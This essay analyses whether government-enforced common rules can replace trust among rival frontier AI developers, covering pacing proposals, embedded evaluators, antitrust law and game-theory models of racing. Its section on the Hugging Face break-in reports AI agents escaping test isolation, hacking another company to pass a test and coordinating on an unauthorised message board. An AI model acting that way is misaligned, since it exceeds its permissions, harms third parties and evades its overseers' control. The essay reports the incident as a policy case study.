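# Trust between rival AI developers, and whether government-enforced common rules can replace it

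## The argument that rivals cannot trust one another and that an enforcer could help

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are the best known in the United States. Several Chinese companies follow close behind, many of them with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Many people inside the American companies think the technology is advancing faster than anyone's ability to make it safe. They say their employers would slow down or test more if they could be sure rivals would do the same, but that they cannot be sure.

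One proposal is to rely on an enforcer instead of trust. An enforcer is a body outside the competing companies that would hold every developer to common safety rules at the same time, and could check compliance and penalise breaches. The rules might require pre-release testing of models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. They might also require pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, though not necessarily stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

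### What the developers compete for, and what caution costs

The companies compete for customers, investors, researchers and computing power. Meta, for example, hired Ruoming Pang away from Apple with a pay package of more than $200 million, according to Felstead (2025) in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. By October 2026, when Anthropic published the prospectus for its public share offering, it had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Mowshowitz reads the company's core plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If that is right, even a small lead is very valuable, because a developer that is three months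 behind may fall further behind as the leader's models speed up work on the next generation.

The same prospectus gives a reason to slow down, because in it Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the prospectus warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic would give up for safety. But its researchers have given similar warnings in their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there (making AI systems behave as intended), wrote that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is above 10%, according to Axios, in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

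In August 2026, after its models had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI gave unusually specific figures on the burden of caution. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models OpenAI meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Experts told Fortune, for *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), that the computing cost of investigating the break-in was probably between $4 million and $15 million. That is a tiny sum for companies that sign computing contracts in the hundreds of billions, and the delay is a greater burden to them.

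### The argument in five steps

1. Caution costs a developer its position. A rival can spend the same weeks and the same processors on a better model.
2. Rivals cannot see whether a developer is being cautious, because most of the relevant work happens on its own machines.
3. A developer can therefore promise caution and break the promise unnoticed.
4. So each developer races, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed.
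5. An enforcer that binds them all at once, and can catch and penalise a breach, removes the reason to race. A developer that slows no longer loses ground by slowing.

Anthropic, itself an AI developer, makes a large part of this case in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), where it describes the situation as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to add safety measures while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concludes that third parties should govern all the relevant developers.

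A company may be able to take small precautions without losing ground to its rivals. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the companies underinvest in safety even judged by their own self-interest, and that safer models would sell better. A company can also slow down alone, as OpenAI did in early August when it delayed a model called Astra over the model's hacking abilities, which Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released Astra early in September, amid talk of a "generational leap", and kept its place at the front. No leading developer has tried a slowdown of six months or a year, which would be a different test.

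The claim that developers cannot easily see what their rivals do is better supported. Outsiders can examine a released model, but they cannot easily examine an internal model, which a developer has trained and may be using but has not released. Nor can they easily count the people and processors assigned to safety. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not know enough about its competitors to tell whether its promises about them apply.

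A commitment is credible when others would notice if it were broken and breaking it would hurt the promiser more than it helped. OpenAI's Charter, as Felstead quotes it, promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. But OpenAI decides which projects fit that description and faces no penalty for deciding that none does, so outsiders could never show that it had broken the promise.

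Antitrust law is one obstacle to the companies signing a contract with one another. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products can look like an illegal restriction of output, and Felstead argues that even the possibility of prosecution may deter companies from cooperating on safety. A contract would also still need an enforcer to inspect the signatories and punish cheating.

Two simple games describe why a developer might race, and they call for different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A developer in this position would race even if it knew its rivals had slowed, because it would then take the lead. So information alone would not stop it, and an enforcer would need penalties that outweigh the gain from cheating. In an assurance game, each side prefers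 to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. A developer in this position races only because it doubts its rivals will cooperate, so reliable information might be enough to stop it.

Journalists usually describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios did in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic's written promises seem to fit an assurance game better. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety, it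 will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in a close race against rivals whose precautions are weak or unknown, which is the case that most resembles the present.

### Schelling's hockey players

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard illustration of how a rule can serve people who cannot act alone. He began with Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, who had suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick. Newsweek asked why players still skated without helmets. One player said that it was foolish to go without one, but that he did so "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear a helmet.

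A column in the Taipei Times (2005) says that hockey players who skate without helmets almost always vote for a helmet rule in secret ballots. It gives no figures for those ballots, but it offers a good explanation for the apparent contradiction. A player without a helmet may see and hear a little better, or frighten opponents more, which raises his team's chance of winning. The other team's players then take theirs off too, so the odds return to where they started and everyone faces a greater risk of injury. Because winning depends on performance relative to the other team, a rule that takes the same small edge from every player leaves no team worse placed. Likewise, if every frontier developer had to spend six weeks testing each new model, their ranking might hardly change.

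It is unclear which game the hockey players are in. The column describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player gains an edge by going without a helmet, whatever the others do. The player in Newsweek sounds as if he would wear a helmet once the others did, which would make it an assurance game. A league rule with penalties works in both games, which is an advantage when nobody is sure of the players' motives.

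Schelling also described a player whose resolve to wear a helmet, formed in the shock of the accident, did not survive the return of ordinary competition. Retellings tend to drop this detail. Don Awrey, shaken by the sight of Green, declared that he would wear a helmet from then on and did not care what anybody said. Schelling remarked that anyone who watched the games on Boston television knew that Awrey wore no helmet.

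The hockey comparison is imperfect because a referee can easily see whether a player is wearing a helmet, while an AI developer's choices may be harder to see. Schelling himself warned that easily visible choices are a special case, and that some choices, such as whether to foul a public pond, are impossible to reveal. A hockey player without a helmet also risks mainly his own injury, while a careless AI developer endangers people outside the industry. That strengthens the case for a rule, but a rule the companies would happily vote for might protect them better than it protects everyone else.

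A sports league's rules also cover every team in it, while rules on AI may leave some developers out. For any group facing this kind of problem, Schelling defined the smallest coalition that gains from restraint even if everyone outside it carries on as before. Some problems need only a small coalition, but for whaling there may be no such coalition, because if enough ships hunt without limit, the whalers who hold back gain nothing, however many of them there are. Whether AI resembles whaling depends on how capable the developers outside the rules are.

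### Three things that trust can mean

People who say that AI companies cannot trust one another may be doubting a rival's intentions, its competence, or its willingness to keep its commitments once the stakes rise.

The most familiar doubts are about intentions. According to Axios, New York legislator Alex Bores complained that technology companies announce one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he said that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. A company can answer such doubts with a costly signal, an act that shows good intentions because a company without them would lose too much by doing it. OpenAI's August pause might count, though it followed a public embarrassment that gave even a cynical company reason to pause.

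A company that sincerely intends to be careful can still fail to control its models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. A rival's promise to be careful is reliable only if the rival is able to keep it, so an enforcer would have to check results as well as effort.

Another doubt is whether a developer will keep its commitments in place. Anthropic had for years committed itself to pausing if its models reached a capability threshold, a level of measured ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt, before the safeguards were ready. It replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026, arguing chiefly that the danger depends on what every developer does, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. An executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if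 competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic made the change openly and by its own procedures. This is worse for voluntary commitments than a secret breach would have been, because inspection cannot prevent a company from lawfully rewriting its own policy. An enforcer has more to offer here than on the other two kinds of doubt, because a company cannot repeal a public rule alone.

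### The break-in at Hugging Face

In 2019, Amanda Askell and colleagues described a race to the bottom on AI safety as a collective action problem. An example came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal tests of their hacking ability. Looking for a way to pass the test, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to an investigation by the research institute METR, about 700 agents (copies of the models acting on their own) took part in the attack over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged messages on a board that no human had authorised. The Washington Examiner covered the investigation in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

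Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models only on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and acknowledged that an internal team had noticed agents using the message board as early as late May. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the test could continue.

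This was a failure of competence that required no bad intentions, and it happened at one of the best-funded companies in the field, during a safety test. If OpenAI needed four days after Hugging Face's announcement to recognise its own models' work, a competitor could not have judged from outside whether OpenAI's testing was safe.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published Pacing the Frontier, a statement asking the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, linked the demand to alarm over the break-in, and reported experts' view that the companies want neutral, government-backed checks because none can credibly slow alone. The break-in cannot be the whole cause, because Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, before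 the break-in was publicly known, and the AI researcher David Krueger told Nolan that many people felt a general unease with several sources. The demand had come mostly from critics of the industry, but in July it came from chief scientists and founders, whose own companies the rules would restrain.

Whether an enforcer could give rival developers what they want depends on four questions of fact. The first is whether anyone can detect a breach. That depends on verification, the checking by outsiders that a developer is doing what it promised or what the law requires, and the work to be checked sits on private machines. The second is whether anyone can punish a breach severely enough to outweigh a lead that may be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The third is whether the enforcer is fair, or whether regulatory capture, the bending of rules or of a regulator to serve the companies being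 regulated, will let the developer with the best lobbyists use the rules against its rivals. The fourth is whether the enforcer's authority reaches everyone who matters. On this last question, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

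## The common rules proposed in 2026

Between July and November 2026, people at the frontier developers called for increasingly strong controls on AI development. In July, employees asked for tools that might one day slow it. By the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive had called for a law that would let the government stop a company from training a model. OpenAI published a vaguer plan on the same day as his proposal.

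### The Pacing the Frontier statement

The signatories of Pacing the Frontier asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). The word "automated" suggests that they were mainly worried about recursive self-improvement, rather than AI products in general.

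The list opened on 28 July with 1,134 signatories. Of these, 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous, according to a copy that a GitHub user saved that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reported 1,273 signatories on 30 July, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August.

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that the signatories worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies such as Thinking Machines, and that they included Amodei. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters his company had helped shape the wording. The executives' involvement makes the statement better evidence that the companies would accept common rules than if only staff had backed it. It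 may also explain why its demands on them are so modest.

The signatories wanted the means to carry out a slowdown if one ever became necessary, but they did not ask for the slowdown itself. They left open who would decide that it was necessary and what would happen to a company that refused. Even if the government had agreed to everything in the statement, no developer would have had to change anything immediately.

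Others read more into the letter. On 4 August, Gottheimer (2026), a Democratic congressman, endorsed it in *STATEMENT* and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road". By the next day, Lifland and colleagues had drafted ideas for US-only rules, which they thought might come first and grow into international ones. They also defined pacing more strictly, as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. Under that definition, someone has to measure capability and have the power to forbid developers from exceeding the specified level.

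### Amodei's three steps

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a three-step plan. Under the plan, companies could keep training models but would have to take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

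His first step was embedded evaluators, outside safety examiners with lasting, employee-like access to a developer. Each company would admit a team from a body such as METR. The team would check the company's practices against its commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of the others. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI chief executives signed, contains similar ideas.

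The evaluators have continuous access, so no particular event has to trigger an inspection. Their main means of pressuring a company is their report. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But a bank supervisor belongs to a public authority that can fine the bank or restrict its business, and the bank cannot ask the supervisor to leave. Evaluators invited by a company have no such powers or protection until a law grants them.

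In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Their governments would help, because Amodei considered some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging". In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

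### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offered what he called an early outline of legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, an account for investors, notes that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five parts:

1. A developer would assess the risks of a frontier model each time it began to train one or to use one internally. It would disclose serious incidents and give the sensitive details to independent evaluators or regulators.
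2. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test frontier models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national-security risks. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators, who would check that its safety practices work as it describes them.
4. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one.
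5. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds. It would block the training or deployment of any model that crossed one without matching gains in safety and security.

The second and fifth parts have a built-in penalty, since the agency can stop the model. In a follow-up, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) calls the combination something close to a licence to train and points out that the agency could act even without an imminent danger. A few months without a new model would probably hurt a frontier developer more than any fine legislators are likely to set. Officials could also misuse this power to ruin one company and spare its rival, and Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

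The other parts make that power usable. An agency can only block a training run that it knows about, so the assessment has to come when training starts, and someone on site has to be able to tell whether the developer filed one. The choice of tester matters too. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended that each developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. If the government does the testing or licenses the testers, as Amodei proposed in November, a developer will find it harder to shop around for a lenient one.

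The waiting period is the most novel of the five rules. It limits the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which each new model helps to build its successor. If no model can start helping until 90 days after its own training ends, there can be at most four such generations in a year. With a 60-day wait, there can be at most six. In practice there would be fewer, because training also takes time. The rule does much less to slow a developer that is far below this limit, and the developer can keep using its older models during the wait.

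Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own, which by the same arithmetic would allow 26 links a year. Amodei argues that even a short delay stops a new model from starting on its successor straight away, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). The article, a Reuters report, attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to competitive pressure. We would expect such a gap if companies will accept more under a common rule than they dare to do alone. But *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei described the 14 days as an experiment that may grow longer, so we should not read too much into the number.

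A law would need to define the work a developer may not do with its new model during the waiting period, and set a penalty for doing it. Anthropic lets its safety and security staff use a new model during this period. That is sensible, but research that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable too, and a company under pressure would have an incentive to classify its projects as safety work. Legislators would also have to decide whether a rival could buy access to the new model and use it for the research its maker has to postpone.

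State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 in California in December 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that it covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 computing operations. The bill would impose a waiting period during which these developers could train and evaluate a model, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier research. It would also cap the share of their computing power that they could use for frontier research. Both rules would begin on 1 April 2027.

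Amodei himself suggested a limit on computing power in September, but he now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, while a cap only slows it down. A developer under a cap does gain nothing by improving its safeguards, and it can still advance by finding more efficient methods. But an inspector can probably count processors more easily than anyone can measure capability, and a rule that nobody can check does little for trust. SB 27's cap may be the better rule for the first year or two, while testers work out whether thresholds can be measured.

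Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas, and he says that obeying it should not protect a company from liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points and would permit only the narrowest federal override of state rules. Federal minimums combined with different state laws are more complicated than a single national standard, but they need not favor some developers over others, since every developer wants to sell in California and New York.

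### OpenAI's shared limits

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI also published on 30 November. They propose that developers agree to limit how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

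Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. The tester records the probability p that the model assigned to each word (or fragment of a word) that came next in a passage. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln p. A model that gives the correct word a probability of one in eight every time has a perplexity of 8, and a lower score means better prediction. The score takes little computation, and rivals could compare results if they all used the same text and divided it up the same way. But perplexity measures only prediction, so a developer could not use it to show that its safeguards were sufficient, which is the harder half of the proposal.

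The two men give no number for the first limit and no timetable, and they don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education writer Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh but hard to refute from the post alone, since rivals have trouble believing in an agreement with no checks or penalties.

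OpenAI had been more definite about government's role at other times. In June, its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* called for a durable federal framework that would build on state laws and on developers' existing voluntary testing with a federal centre. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman supported independent auditors in his reply to Amodei's September essay. The November post may therefore set out goals for rules that OpenAI expects somebody else to write. Of the two proposals, still only Amodei's outline specifies who could stop a training run.

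### Why the companies cannot simply agree

A contract among developers to slow down together would raise problems under the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Good motives may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule of the National Society of Professional Engineers that barred members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to weigh whether competition was bad for safety and said such arguments belonged before Congress. Courts are more tolerant of joint technical standards, so developers could probably share information about attacks, or agree on how to run a test, with fairly little legal risk. An agreement on how fast to improve their models would be much riskier.

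*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI within about a week of Amodei's September essay, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. The plaintiffs based their complaint on public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs may well lose, since chief executives who praise each other's essays have not obviously made an agreement. Even so, company lawyers will have noticed that public statements were enough to prompt a lawsuit.

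Congress could respond with an antitrust exemption, which would permit the companies to agree, or with a mandate, which would require them to act. Under an exemption, the companies would write the terms, and any of them could stay out. That might be enough in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company could sign, cheat and lose only its reputation. A mandate also covers companies that would otherwise stay out, and it can carry penalties. It removes most of the antitrust problem too, because a developer that waits 60 days on the government's orders has not agreed to anything with its rivals.

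The exemption's main attraction is speed, and I would not put much weight on it.

Both routes need Congress to pass a law and the president to sign it. Parekh recalls that Washington called the September plan a hoax. The Justice Department can send companies a letter saying in advance that it does not intend to sue over a particular agreement, but private plaintiffs like the four consumers can still sue.

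Some critics doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption at all. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. One reason for suspicion is that any developer can test more or wait longer on its own without breaking antitrust law. Courts have also long allowed competitors to lobby together for legislation, so the companies can campaign for a mandate without an exemption. An exemption would let them discuss the timing of their products in private, and a joint slowdown tends to preserve the companies' existing ranking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

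"Ruse" seems too strong for Amodei, who by November was asking for an agency that could block his own company's models, and the lawsuit shows that the legal risk is real. But the critics are right about the remedy, because a mandate would achieve nearly everything an exemption could and would add penalties. If Congress grants an exemption anyway, it could limit the exemption to named safety measures, with officials present and an expiry date.

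### An industry body with legal powers

Another proposal, which falls between the two, would have developers join an industry body that writes and enforces safety rules under government supervision. It is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) in American finance. FINRA is a private non-profit organisation, but nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public has to join it. It examines the firms and can fine them, suspend them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

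An AI version would need the same compulsory membership, or the least careful developer would stay out. The body would sanction any member that broke its rules, at most by withdrawing the right to train or sell frontier models. It could pay salaries closer to the industry's than a government agency can, and might revise its tests faster than Congress revises a law. But its members would fund it and supply much of its expertise, which creates a risk of regulatory capture.

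Government supervision would protect such a body from antitrust suits. In 1963 the Supreme Court let a Dallas securities dealer sue the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their private telephone lines to him without explanation. The Court allowed the suit because no federal agency could review the exchange's decision. In 1975 it let the exchange's fixed commissions stand because the Securities and Exchange Commission had the power to oversee them. A group of AI developers that no agency supervised would resemble the exchange in the 1963 case.

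| Rule | What it fixes in the trust problem | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment when training or internal use begins | Regulators learn about internal models that outsiders cannot see | The developer assesses itself |
| Mandatory testing, with power to block | A developer cannot proceed on its word alone | Whether the tests find the real dangers, and whether officials use the power fairly |
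| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders can see whether a company keeps its commitments | Who appoints and pays them, and what follows a bad report |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | No developer gains by putting a new model straight to work on the next | Where safety research ends, and the penalty for cheating |
| Capability thresholds | A company that waits for safeguards does not lose ground to one that would not | Where the thresholds lie and how to measure them |
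| Cap on research computing (SB 27) | Rivals face a limit that inspectors can count | More efficient methods, and the lack of any reward for safety |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Rivals have a common yardstick | The first limit, the timetable, the checker and the penalty |
| Antitrust exemption | Companies can agree openly without fear of a lawsuit | Companies that stay out, and members that cheat |
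| Supervised industry body | Members' promises become enforceable | Independence from the members, and developers abroad |

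## Game models of racing without an enforcer

The case for government-enforced rules rests on the claim that developers left to themselves will race. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives conditions under which that is true and others under which rivals can hold one another back without an enforcer.

### Two labs and two games

In this game, two labs must each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to Pace or Race over the coming year. The numbers below measure how much each lab values an outcome, counting profit, safety and anything else it cares about. Lab A's payoff comes first in each cell.

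| Prisoner's dilemma | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Lab A thinks Lab B will pace with probability p. Pacing is then worth 3p to Lab A on average, and racing is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p. Racing is therefore worth 1 more than pacing, whatever p is. Lab B reasons in the same way, so both race, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both paced.

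In an assurance game, a lab that races alone does worse than if it had held back along with its rival, perhaps because it ends up with a dangerous model it doesn't know how to control.

| Assurance game | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A paces | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Lab A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Pacing is now worth 4p, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Pacing is at least as good as racing when p is at least one half. A lab that puts p at 60% will pace (2.4 against 2.2), and a lab that puts it at 40% will race (1.6 against 1.8). Joint pacing and joint racing are both equilibria, which means that neither lab gains by changing its choice alone. Two labs that would both prefer to slow down can therefore keep racing simply because each doubts that the other will pace.

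Trust can solve the assurance game but not the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma the payoffs have to change, for example through a fine that reliably lowers the payoff of any lab that races by more than 1.

### Which game the developers are in

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes these remarks to suggest that each firm would prefer to slow down if its rivals did, which would make the race an assurance game.

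The remarks fit a prisoner's dilemma just as well. A lab in that game also prefers a joint pause to a joint race (a payoff of 3 rather than 1), so it could sincerely advocate a joint pause and then cheat. Telling the games apart would require seeing what a lab did after its rivals had actually stopped and couldn't watch it. No frontier developer has been in that position.

Which game the companies are in may also change as the technology does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does as long as the danger is small compared with the profit from a better product. Once the danger is large enough, the firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. The same two companies could therefore move from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game without any change in their character. If they disagree about the danger, one could face a prisoner's dilemma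 while the other faces an assurance game. The one that fears disaster less will then race, and the other will have no good reason to hold back.

Anthropic's written promises suggest an assurance game, as does Amodei's high estimate of extinction risk, if sincere. But rivals can't observe whether he is sincere, and one developer with prisoner's dilemma payoffs is enough to undermine cooperation among the rest.

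### Five conditions that help

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while they were at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) derived five conditions that favour cooperation from five numbers for each lab: four payoffs and the probability *p* it assigns to the other lab cooperating. A lab's payoff is *a* when both labs cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it defects alone and *d* when both defect. It should cooperate when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. In an assurance game, that happens once *p* exceeds (*d* − *b*) / (*a* − *c* + *d* − *b*).

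The table applies each condition to the assurance game above. The sizes of the changes are only illustrative.

| Condition | Change to the game | Belief needed to pace |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | None, but the lab grows surer that its rival will pace | 1/2 |
| Shared upside | Joint pacing rises from 4 to 6 | 1/4 |
| Low exposure | Pacing alone rises from 0 to 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Low advantage | Racing alone falls from 3 to 1 | 1/4 |
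| Shared downside | Joint racing falls from 1 to 0.5 | 1/3 |

Liability law reduces what a company gains by cutting corners, whether or not its rivals do the same, because the company expects to pay for accidents. Customers who pay more for safe products increase the benefit of mutual cooperation and reduce what a company loses if it is careful and its rivals are not. Askell and colleagues add that cooperation is harder in a close contest, because a lab gains more from cheating when it can overtake a rival.

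Fear of a shared catastrophe restrains a lab only if the lab's own restraint makes the catastrophe less likely. If a rival's model causes a catastrophe, the lab that paced suffers along with everyone else. Its payoff from pacing alone then falls as far as its payoff from joint racing, so d − b stays the same and the belief it needs in order to pace is still one half. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) summarises a 2025 model by Tan with a harsher result. In that model, the leader and the follower bear the same expected loss from disaster, so the loss cancels out when a lab compares leading with following, and labs race even when the risk-adjusted value of racing is negative.

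Cooperation is easier between rivals who meet repeatedly. Suppose the two labs play the prisoner's dilemma every year, and each will pace until the other races and then race forever. A lab that races first gains 1 that year (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3). If δ is the chance of another round, a lab does at least as well by pacing whenever δ is at least one third. Askell and colleagues think for this reason that one-shot games make the problem look worse than it is. They also warn that very rapid AI progress could make the contest something like a single round again. A developer that expects recursive self-improvement to settle the race next year has little reason to fear retaliation the year after.

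### Signals that an opportunist would not send

A lab that wants its rival to pace would like to seem trustworthy, but an opportunist can make the same assurances. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, by the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000), examines when actions can be more convincing. Its main result is that reassurance can succeed if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Kydd applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

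Yoder and Haynes (2020) give a numerical version in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Each player is either benign or hostile, and knows only its own type. A benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperator. For a hostile player, these two payoffs are reversed. Either type gets −1 if the other exploits it and 0 if both defect. They play two rounds, and the first is worth only a fraction of the second.

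Suppose each player sees a 20% chance that the other is benign, and the first round is worth half as much as the second. Suppose also that players expect benign types to open by cooperating and hostile types to open by defecting, so the opening move reveals a player's type. With these payoffs, a benign player can expect 0.2 from cooperating in the first round and 0.1 from defecting. A hostile player can expect 0.2 from defecting immediately, but only 0.1 from cooperating first to appear benign and exploiting the other player later. Neither type gains by changing its opening move, so the signal is believable.

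With 20% trust, though, the signal works only if the first round is worth between 40% and 67% of the second. Below that range, hostile players risk little enough by cooperating that they fake the signal, and above it, benign players don't dare to cooperate. With 10% trust, the range shrinks to between 20% and 25%. Kydd concludes that some workable range exists however low trust is. This is true in the model but not very reassuring if players have to set the stakes within such a narrow range. When Yoder and Haynes tested the game on real people, participants cooperated less than the theory predicts.

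Anthropic's 14-day wait and OpenAI's two-week pause are probably small enough gestures that a company intending to race might make them too. Stopping alone for six months would be far more convincing, but a careful company might reasonably be too frightened to try it. Under the theory, companies should build up from small gestures to large ones, but a fast race may not leave enough time.

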